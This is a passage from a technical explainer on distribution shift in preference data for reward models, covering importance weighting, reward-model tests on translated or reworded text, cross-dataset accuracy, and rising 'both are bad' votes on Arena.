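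- P_new(x) / P_old(x), for the prompt
- π_new(a | x) π_new(b | x) / [π_old(a | x) π_old(b | x)], for the responses
- P_new(c | x, a, b) / P_old(c | x, a, b), for the choice

The prompt ratio is 1 because the prompts come from the same source. The choice ratio is 1 if raters would still make each choice with the same probability. This is the covariate-shift assumption, and the method needs it because the human choice probabilities are unknown. Once they cancel, only the response ratio remains, which a developer can calculate because a language model gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response.

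In the example with A, B and C, the old data contain A-B, B-C and A-C pairs in the proportions 8 : 8 : 1. Weights of 1/8, 1 and 8 change these to 1 : 8 : 8, the proportions under the later policy. The retrained reward model scores B above A, although 70% of raters prefer A. The model is still misspecified, and weighting has moved its error to A-B pairs, which the later policy seldom produces.

If preferences had also changed, the choice ratio would remain in the weight. For example, if the share of raters who prefer A to B fell from 70% to 40%, each old record in which A won would need an additional factor of 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57, and each record in which B won would need 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The response ratio cannot make this correction because it is the same whichever response won, so A would still win 70% of the A-B pairs after reweighting. A developer would need new labels to estimate the choice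 ratio.

An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), multiplies the DPO loss by the current policy's probability of each response but doesn't divide by the old policy's probability. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to generate every response. In the example, WPO would change the proportions from 8 : 8 : 1 to 1 : 8 : 1, leaving A-C pairs far too rare.

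Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighting scheme that approximates what a developer would learn from data that covered all possible responses evenly. It weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies therefore share one weight, and adding them barely changed the scores in the Paris test. Ackermann and colleagues instead want a reward model that is accurate for the responses the current policy produces, even if that means neglecting most others.

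### Support, variance and flattened weights

Weighting can only use responses that are in the data. Formally, the old policy must give some probability to every response the new policy can write, which is a condition on the support of the two distributions. Language models satisfy it because they give every possible string of tokens a probability above zero. But in practice, if the old policy had a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a certain kind of response, a dataset of a few hundred thousand pairs will almost certainly not contain it, so weighting cannot account for it.

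Even when the old data include the relevant responses, there may be few of them. Of 1,000 pairs in the old A, B and C data, only about 59 compare A with C, but after weighting these carry 47% of the total weight. The 1,000 weighted pairs are about as informative as 236 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

The problem is much worse for real responses, because their probabilities are products over many tokens. Ackermann and colleagues' chat responses have up to 106 tokens, so a pair can have 212. If the new policy gave each token a probability only 10% higher than the old policy did, the weight would be 1.1 to the power of 212, or about 600 million. A few records could then outweigh all the others. The error bound they prove for their method grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. One of its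 terms is that weight divided by the square root of the number of records, so if the weight is 10 times larger, it takes 100 times as much data to keep that term the same size.

The usual solution is to accept some bias in exchange for less variance. Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 applies the full correction, and η = 0 counts every record equally. Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001 in all their language-model experiments. They also smoothed the ratio by replacing its denominator with 0.9 times the old probability plus 0.1 times the new one, so the ratio cannot exceed 10.

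| Probability of the pair under the new policy | Weight with η = 0.001 | Weight after smoothing as well |
|---|---|---|
| a million times higher | 1.014 | 1.002 |
| 8 times higher | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| a million times lower | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| 10⁵⁰ times lower | 0.891 | 0.891 |

The method can therefore barely increase a record's influence. It can reduce that influence somewhat more for pairs that have become extraordinarily unlikely. The paper describes the exponent as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for a pair with 212 tokens, the geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.005, nearly five times the one the paper uses.

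### Experiments with simulated raters

The first experiment uses unflattened weights and is small enough to plot. It has one prompt, and each response is a point in a square. The true reward has many bumps across the square, which a reward model with only four hidden units cannot reproduce. With ordinary training, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own samples soon declined, and the true reward improved at first and then fell. When the researchers reweighted the old comparisons and retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

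The language-model experiments cover two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chat requests. Skywork-Reward, a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters, served as the rater. It scored both responses in each of 278,496 pairs, and the response with the higher score was always labeled as preferred. The same model later judged the trained policies by comparing their responses with reference responses from each dataset.

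This design isolates covariate shift because the simulated rater's P(c | z) stays the same throughout. The rater also gives each response a single score, so its preferences cannot conflict as those for A, B and C do. The misspecification must come from another source, such as the limited capacity of a small reward model imitating a larger one.

The baseline is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The full method pauses PPO after every 100,000 training samples to retrain the reward model with new weights. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference responses. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

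| Task and policy | DPO | PPO | Full method, two reward models | Full method, three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9 | 70.3 | 64.9* | 78.6* | 79.8* |
| Chat, Pythia 1 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

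\* With GRPO, a variant of PPO.

The full method beat PPO in every row, by wide margins on summaries and by two to four points on chat. Only the first row averages multiple runs. Across its three runs, the standard deviation was 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for the full method with two reward models and 1.7 with three. Each chat result comes from a single run, so the differences there could be partly due to chance. In a repeat of the first summarization experiment, with GPT-4.1 nano as both rater and judge, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, and the full method won 62.9% with two reward models and 70.4% with three.

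### How much the weights contribute

Besides reweighting, the full method changes how PPO is run. PPO normally subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting policy, to stop the policy from drifting too far. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model, they replace the starting policy in this penalty with the latest one, which lets the policy move further from its original starting point. They also reset the value function, the part of PPO that predicts reward.

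They tested these changes separately in single runs of the summarization task with Pythia 1B:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL reference and keeping the original reward model gains 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the full method with two reward models. The 1.1-point difference is well within the variation between runs. With three reward models, the full method is 4.2 points ahead, which is stronger evidence but still comes from one run. Ackermann and colleagues justify the new reference by arguing that the retrained reward model is more accurate near the latest policy, but in this test most of the gain appeared without any retraining.

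A weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. PPO did not match the full method even with the best of several penalty strengths, and the full method's own penalty strength had not been tuned.

There is no comparison with a reward model retrained with equal weights. A second training run on the same data can produce a model with different mistakes, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's mistakes might improve even if every weight were exactly 1. With η = 0.001, the weights are close enough to 1 to make this a serious possibility.

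The tests of other exponents also give little evidence that importance weighting causes the improvement. In a separate set of single runs, PPO won 64.4% of comparisons. The full method with two reward models and no additional smoothing won 74.3% at η = 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. At η = 0.03 a millionfold ratio gives a weight of 1.5, a noticeable correction, yet the win rate was no higher than at 0.001, where the weights are almost equal. The experiments are good evidence for the full procedure, but the evidence for importance weighting itself comes mainly from the two-dimensional example and the theory.

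### How error can grow with distance from the rated data

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on how badly a reward model can misjudge a policy. Let D_train be the distribution of prompts and responses behind the preference data, and D_new the distribution under the current policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then

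|average error of the reward model under D_new| ≤ C × √(mean squared error under D_train)

C = √(average under D_train of (D_new / D_train)²)

C is the root mean square of the importance ratio for single responses. It equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and increases as the policy puts more probability on responses that were rare in the data. In the example with A, B and C, the change from the early policy to the later one gives C = 2.55, so a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on the original responses could be off by as much as 0.255 on average under the later policy.

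This is an upper bound, and the actual error may be much lower. For long responses, the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful. C is at least e^(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the current distribution from the rated one, so a divergence of 20 makes C at least 22,000. Developers also cannot compute the error on the right-hand side from comparisons alone, because it measures distance from a true reward that nobody observes.

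The bound is more useful as a guide to collecting data. Tang and colleagues split C into a part for changed prompts and a part for changed responses, since the two have different remedies, and note that preference data from a policy closer to the current one reduces the mismatch. By the definition of C, if a fraction f of the rated data comes from D_new, the ratio D_new / D_train cannot exceed 1/f, so C cannot exceed 1/√f. With half the data from the current policy, C is at most 1.41 however far the policy has moved, and in the example it falls from 2.55 to 1.24.

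### Fresh comparisons and new raters

The obvious alternative to reweighting is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses, as Meta did in successive batches for Llama 2. New comparisons can cover responses that the old policy would never have written, and there are no extreme weights to flatten. But Ackermann and colleagues call fresh labelling "both costly and time-consuming", whereas retraining the reward model twice added less than two hours to a nine-hour PPO run on eight processors.

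Developers who add a new batch to the old data also need to decide which policy the reward model should fit. If the two batches in the A, B and C example are equally large, a model fitted to both batches scores A 0.18 points above B. A model fitted only to the later policy's pairs scores B 0.50 points above A. Pooling the batches produces the best fit for a mixture of the two policies, which may be a sensible target if the policy could return to its earlier responses.

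Pooling also assumes that the raters' rule has stayed the same. Meta added raters while collecting preference data for Llama 2, which may have broken that assumption. If the new raters judge differently, the later batch brings concept shift into a dataset that the developer was updating to correct covariate shift. Suppose the original raters don't care about length, and the new ones prefer the longer of two responses 70% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons from each group, the longer response wins 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the longer response 0.41 points higher, but the correct difference is 0 for the original raters and 0.85 for the new ones.

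A small change in the rater pool can have a large effect on what a policy writes. Munos and colleagues describe three types of raters, each with one strong preference among three responses and no preference otherwise. The three preferences form a cycle. When the types are almost equally common, a small change in their proportions determines which response gets the highest reward. If the first type is slightly rarer than the other two, a policy that maximises reward writes only the first response, and if it is slightly more common, the policy writes only the second. Munos and colleagues propose an alternative policy that mixes all three responses, in proportions that change gradually with the rater pool.

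Reinforcement learning then magnifies the change in reward. For a policy that maximises expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, the ideal solution is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects this formula to importance weighting, because the exponential is the ratio between the new policy and the reference, up to a constant. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the formula to trace the effects of a change in raters' states. If the change shifts the difference in reward between two responses by Δr, it multiplies their relative odds under the ideal policy by exp(Δr / λ). At λ = 0.05, the penalty strength in most of Ackermann and colleagues' Pythia experiments, a shift of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4.

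Whether the new raters' influence is an error depends on whose preferences the developer wants. If the new raters represent the intended users better than the original raters did, the old labels need correcting, and the response ratio cannot correct them. Giving recent records more weight regardless of their content is a correction for concept shift, but it also has a drawback when the older records contain the only comparisons of certain responses, because those comparisons then count for less.

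## Reward models tested on changed prompts and changed responses

Covariate shift in preference data can come from new prompts (prompt shift) or new responses (response shift). A reward model may stay accurate under one but not the other, so researchers have tested them separately.

### Translated prompts and translated responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a public dataset in which people had chosen the better of two English summaries of a text. The text is the prompt, and the summaries are the responses. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and tested a small reward model trained on English comparisons. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the summary people had preferred.

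| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. The language made little difference. With translated responses, accuracy ranged from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

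LeVine and colleagues then scrambled the English text by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words, raising the probability of a change step by step. Again, changes to the responses hurt performance more than changes to the prompts. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than they expected. Nobody can check a summary against random words, so the reward model was presumably relying on features of the summaries themselves, such as fluency.

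Comparing two scores also protects accuracy when the prompt changes. If a French prompt lowers both scores by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the prediction. Translating the responses may distort each one differently, and those errors do not cancel.

### Confidence on unfamiliar text

The last column of the table gives the calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident about each of 100 pairs should get about 80 of them right. To compute the error, LeVine and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap across groups, giving larger groups more weight.

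Translated responses raised the calibration error from 14.5% to 20.0%, while translated prompts lowered it slightly. When responses were lightly scrambled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell as well, and calibration was better than on the original text.

A reward model can be well calibrated on gibberish without being able to tell which response is better. If it gives both responses the same score, its confidence is 50%, and if it is right half the time, its calibration error is zero. The overconfident range is more worrying because the model has become less reliable and its scores don't show it. Results on the translations resembled those on text with about 15% of its words scrambled, which is in that range. A policy in training may well produce similar cases, since its new responses are still readable.

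Reward models are not always overconfident on new responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the reward is an AI judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct. The researchers compared the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 answers in each training run. The judge stayed calibrated as the policy's answers changed, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. But whether an answer matches a key is better defined than which of two summaries a person would prefer.

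### Old labels on translated text

LeVine and colleagues had no French, Spanish or German raters. They kept each label from the original English pair, and that label is correct for the translated pair only if its readers would make the same choice. If the translation garbles the better summary, a French reader might prefer the other one. A reward model that agreed with this reader would then be scored as wrong. Keeping the old labels therefore assumes that translation changes z without any concept shift.

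A small error in this assumption could matter a great deal. Suppose the reward model agrees with real readers on a share p of the translated pairs, and translation reverses the readers' preference in a share f of them, independently of whether the model is right. Then

measured accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If translating the summaries reversed 15% of preferences (f = 0.15), a reward model that was as accurate in French as in English (p = 0.723) would still fall to a measured accuracy of 65.6%, almost exactly the observed drop. The real value of f is unknown. It is probably lower when only the prompts are translated, because the summaries stay intact, so bad labels may also explain part of the difference between the accuracy drops for translated prompts and translated responses. LeVine and colleagues say it is unclear whether the original preferences still hold for their heavily scrambled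 text.

Later multilingual tests leave the same question open. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that they did better where the translations were better. Clean text may be easier to score, or poor translations may have made the labels wrong. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) also reports unreliable scores for translated responses and suggests that distorted translations may be the cause. But wrong labels can't explain all of the older models' errors, because *CroCo* (2026) reports that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, outperformed the M-RewardBench baselines on translated prompts and responses.

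### New articles and new response models

Another approach is to test reward models on new material that has its own labels. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, did this separately for prompts and responses to find out whether DPO produces as good a reward model as ordinary training does. A DPO-trained policy can score responses through the probability ratio in its loss, which makes it an implicit reward model. Ordinary reward models are called explicit.

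To test the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same human labellers had judged all three sets. Because a different text needs a different summary, this test changed the responses as well as the prompts, whereas LeVine and colleagues could translate a prompt and keep the same summaries.

For the response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged responses from several language models. They kept the prompts of its validation set and generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of which had further preference training. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using the original dataset's procedure. This avoids inherited labels and keeps the type of judge constant, but it still assumes that GPT-4 applies the same standard to the new responses as to the old ones.

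The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in both tests. Using three language models, Lin and colleagues also trained reward models on one of three datasets and tested them on five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on held-out data from the training set, about what chance would predict, and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets. When Gemma 2B was trained on Anthropic's data, for example, both types scored 70.8% on held-out pairs, but on the other datasets the explicit model averaged 64.1% and the implicit one 59.7%.

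The difference between the reward models also appeared in the policies trained with them. Lin and colleagues took a DPO-trained policy that won 10.1% of comparisons against GPT-4 and trained it for two more rounds of DPO on new prompts, using a reward model to choose between its responses. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that which type of reward model does better depends on the kind of shift. They trained both types on UltraFeedback, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then kept the test prompts unchanged and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They also tested on mathematics and code, where both prompts and responses are new.

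| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models were better on reworded responses, though they lost more accuracy than the implicit models did. On mathematics and code, the implicit models were ahead by almost ten points. Razin and colleagues explain why implicit models handle new wording badly, but they don't have a full explanation for the reversal on mathematics and code.

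An implicit model calculates its score from the probabilities of the exact words in a response. When training raises the probability of one word, it takes probability away from other words that could appear in its place, including synonyms. An explicit model calculates its score from the language model's internal representation of the text, in which paraphrases tend to be close together.

One experiment demonstrated the effect with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The reward models were trained to prefer four replies that express agreement over four that express disagreement. When the test replies used different words, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. The test replies can safely inherit the training labels because the new wording still expresses the same agreement or disagreement.

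### Newer evidence on prompts

Several later experiments support the finding that responses matter more than prompts. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested how reward models score solutions to mathematics problems when parts of the input are removed. Deleting the whole question changed the scores less than deleting all the solution steps and leaving only the final answer.

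*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the format of responses could make leading reward models less accurate. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard test set, the preferred solution always had its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the rejected one always had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%. This is a response shift with little doubt about the labels, since moving an answer out of a box does not make it wrong.

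However, newer reward models respond strongly to a prompt that doesn't fit the response. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) rescored responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset after replacing their prompts with random others. For five widely used reward models, the average score fell by between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations. When each response was scored with the right prompt and four wrong ones, the right prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% expected by chance. Rewording the prompt accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in scores.

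Given these results, the small drop with translated prompts in the 2023 test is weak evidence that reward models ignore prompts. A translated prompt still contains the same request, so translation should barely affect a good reward model. The result with random prompts is better evidence, but it covers only one small model from 2023.

A reward model whose scores change sharply when the prompt is wrong may still rank responses badly, because the wrong prompt may lower the scores of both responses equally. *RMGAP* (2026) tests rankings directly. It uses four responses in different styles, each paired with a prompt that a language model wrote to suit it. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for the precise legal meaning, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The responses stay the same, but the right choice changes with the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B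 scored 70.0% on average. In the test with random prompts, the same model had given the highest score to the right prompt for 99% of responses. It seems much better at recognising an irrelevant answer than at choosing which of several relevant answers suits a particular user.

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the overall level of scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts by length. All 17 reward models they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although people had rated the responses in both halves about equally helpful. If users started to write longer prompts, the average reward could fall with no change in response quality. This matters to a developer who keeps every response above a fixed score, but not to one who only compares responses to the same prompt. For five of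 six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of the older HelpSteer data kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2.

### Moving to a different dataset

A developer who reuses a reward model often changes much more than the prompts or the responses. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one helpfulness dataset and tested them on others, and did the same for harmlessness. They mainly studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained strong models on the original labels. The table shows the second group's accuracy on the three helpfulness datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model.

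| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Some test sets are harder than others, so the fair comparison is between models in the same column, which were tested on the same pairs. On Anthropic's pairs, a model trained on HelpSteer3 was 11.7 points less accurate than one trained on Anthropic's own data. On HelpSteer3's pairs, the model trained on Anthropic's data was 11.6 points less accurate than the one trained on HelpSteer3.

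On the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a reward model trained on its training set scored 89.3%, but one trained on another dataset, RAIL, scored 96.5%. Over both categories and two families of language models, training on a different dataset lowered the score by an average of 5.2 points, with an average drop of 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness.

Poor labels explain little of this gap. When Le and colleagues replaced the original labels with the weaker model's, without otherwise changing the training method, the average gap grew from 5.2 to 6.4 points.

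They call the change between datasets a compound shift, because several things differ at once. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's data. The judges and their instructions differ too. Anthropic's raters simply chose between two responses, HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's ratings on several criteria. Among the harmlessness datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF records which response is safer, while RAIL combines several criteria for responsible AI.

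Every factor in the probability of a preference record may therefore have changed, from P(x) to the rater's rule for choosing, so Le and colleagues do not attribute the lost accuracy to a single cause. If GPT-4 and Anthropic's raters would choose differently on the same pair, some of the loss is concept shift, and even a reward model that predicted Anthropic's raters perfectly would lose accuracy on UltraFeedback. The same caution applies to the broader tests by Lin and colleagues, in which people labelled four of the six datasets and GPT-4 labelled the other two.

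The ambiguity can arise even when the dataset stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares AI judges that reason before they answer with judges that only answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set, but training with them did not reliably produce better policies. One possible explanation is that they generalize less well to the new responses a policy writes during training. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, partly because the reference judge that rated the policies may also have applied different preferences to those responses.

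## Arena voters who reject both answers more often

When a developer reuses a reward model on another dataset, so much changes at once that it is hard to tell which change reduced the model's accuracy. Causes are easier to isolate on Arena because, for more than a year, it kept showing visitors new answers from some of the same models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors became steadily more likely to reject both answers from a given pair of models. But in the 2024 votes, visitors who chose a winner picked the stronger model about as often at the end as at the start.

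### Votes on models that did not change

Arena's visitors can vote for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only afterwards. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran Arena, published a log of 1.8 million votes. For each vote, the log lists the two models, the visitor's choice, the time and features of the prompt, but not the text of the prompt or answers.

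Chen and colleagues kept only the votes between models with fixed versions. Of the 129 models in the log, 33 were dated snapshots that their vendors describe as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 had openly published weights. The other 23 names could have referred to different versions at different times, so the researchers excluded them. They then compared each of the remaining 2,231 model pairs with itself over time, so the arrival of better models could not affect the result.

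| Outcome | Average share | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The rise in "both are bad" is many times its standard error of about 0.2 points, while the changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The share of votes rejecting both answers rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. On average, the later votes came about five months after the earlier ones.

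The evidence for a stable ranking comes from 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes. Over the seven months of 2024 data, the stronger model's share of wins changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points (a 95% interval), while rejections rose by about 14 points. Earlier, the share had fallen to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then settled at four to six points below that level from December. But few people voted in those early months, and they compared only a small set of models, so the fall may mean little. The 2024 figure averages many pairs, so opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out.

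### Checks on prompts, serving and the interface

Even when the pair of models is fixed, the input z varies, because visitors keep writing new prompts and the models generate new answers. If visitors had started to ask harder questions, both models would have failed more often even if voters' standards had stayed the same, which would be covariate shift.

LMSYS used a language model to tag every prompt for seven kinds of difficulty, with the same criteria for the whole log. When Chen and colleagues controlled for these tags, for the prompt's language, and for whether it involved code or mathematics, the trend fell only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, it was 1.30 points a month. On prompts that many visitors had submitted, it was 1.61, but the standard error was 0.96, so that result could be chance.

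Prompts may also have changed in ways the log doesn't capture. The recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. In a sensitivity analysis, unrecorded features could account for the whole trend only if they raised that figure to 23%, assuming they were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require the text of the prompts.

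A model with fixed weights can still answer differently if its host changes its standing instructions or the limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in 40 models and classed only eight as having stable answer lengths. Llama 3 8B's answers, for example, got about 5% longer each month. Among pairs of stable models, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.16 points a month, less than in the full data but still far more than chance would explain. These pairs also cover different months from the full data, so the difference between the two increases can't be used to measure how much changes by hosts contributed.

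Arena's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period, and 11 of the changes were large. Rejections rose by 2.61 points a month when the trend is measured only between the large changes, and by 1.03 points a month when it is measured between all 56. Traffic and rejections both jumped in the last week of the log, and without that week the trend is 1.56 points a month. All 28 versions of the analysis show a rise, but the estimates range from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

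### Returning voters and newcomers

Chen and colleagues found that individual voters became harsher and that new visitors were harsher than the old ones, both of which could contribute to a growing share of "both are bad" votes.

The analysis of returning voters covers 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over at least a month. These were 6% of the identifiers but accounted for 29% of the votes. Compared with their own earlier votes, the rate at which these voters rejected both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. In a smaller group who judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rate rose by 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68.

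The analysis of newcomers used only each identifier's first recorded vote. The chance that this vote rejected both answers rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival. In August 2024, a first vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than in May 2023.

The identifiers come from network addresses, so they separate new voters from returning ones imperfectly. A regular visitor with a new internet connection looks like a newcomer, and several people in one office may look like a single returning voter. Still, if only the mix of voters had changed, the trend among returning identifiers should have been much weaker than the overall trend, but it was slightly stronger.

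Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that people get used to better AI and judge older models against it. Seeing one strong model doesn't seem to be enough, since voters who had just seen one were no harsher on the next pair. But the average strength of Arena's models rose almost exactly in line with the date, so the log doesn't show whether voters rejected more answers because of better AI or because of something else that grew over the same months. It also doesn't show whether voters came to demand more or to notice more flaws.

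### Concept shift behind a steady label frequency

If the controls for prompts and serving are adequate, P(c | z) changed, which is concept shift. For returning voters, the change was in P(c | x, a, b, k), the last factor in the probability of a record. The newcomers changed P(k), the mix of raters, which also counts as concept shift for any model that doesn't know who is voting.

Voters' increasing harshness barely showed in the label frequencies. Across all votes on the site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period, the models improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Better answers made rejections rarer, which is covariate shift, but harsher voters made them more common, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

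A developer who kept only the votes with a winner would have seen little change in P(c | z) in 2024. If they also used the rejections, for example to teach a model when no answer is good enough, they would have mixed labels made under different standards. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* could also mark "neither response is valid", but were told to do so only for egregious failures, such as when neither response follows the prompt's instructions.

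### What a correction for prior probability shift would do

When one label becomes more common, an engineer might reach for the correction used on the spam filter. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give it for any number of labels:

P_new(c | z) = w(c) P_old(c | z) / Σ w(c′) P_old(c′ | z), summed over all labels c′

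w(c) = P_new(c) / P_old(c)

Each label's old probability is multiplied by how much more common that label has become, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Only the ratios between the weights matter. Suppose voters on one pair choose A with probability 0.50, B with probability 0.30 and "both are bad" with probability 0.20, and the engineer doubles the weight of "both are bad":

| | A wins | B wins | Both are bad | Total |
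|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| After weighting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| New probability | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 1.00 |

The odds of "both are bad" double against each answer, but the odds of A against B stay at 5 to 3, so A still wins 62.5% of the votes that have a winner. This is roughly the pattern on Arena in 2024. A rise of 1.71 points a month from 17.1% increases the odds of rejection by about 13% a month, enough to double them in about six months.

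Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe a reward model in which this change has a simple meaning. They treat rejection as a third option with a reward of zero:

P(A wins) = exp(R_A) / (1 + exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is then the log-odds of choosing A over rejecting both answers, and a response with a reward above zero counts as acceptable. In the example, R_A is 0.92 and R_B is 0.41. If voters raise their standard enough to double the odds of rejection, both rewards fall by 0.69, to 0.22 and −0.29. A still leads by 0.51, so a system that only ranks responses would behave as before. But B's reward is now below zero, so a system that withholds unacceptable responses would withhold it.

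If a developer duplicated every "both are bad" record to balance the labels, the data would show the same 0.417, 0.25 and 0.333 without any change in the voters. Rho and Lee warn against such rebalancing because it shifts every reward by a constant, so zero no longer has its original meaning. Duplicating records by label, like deleting them by label, is a true prior probability shift, which the weights can undo exactly.

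### Why the Arena shift is not prior probability shift

Even if the odds of rejection had doubled for every pair on Arena, the change would not be prior probability shift, which also requires P(z | c) to stay the same. Suppose half of all pairs are strong and half are weak, and voters at first reject 10% of the strong pairs and 30% of the weak ones. Weak pairs then account for 75% of the rejections. After the odds double, voters reject 18.2% of the strong pairs and 46.2% of the weak ones, which changes P(z | c) by lowering the weak pairs' share of rejections to 71.7%.

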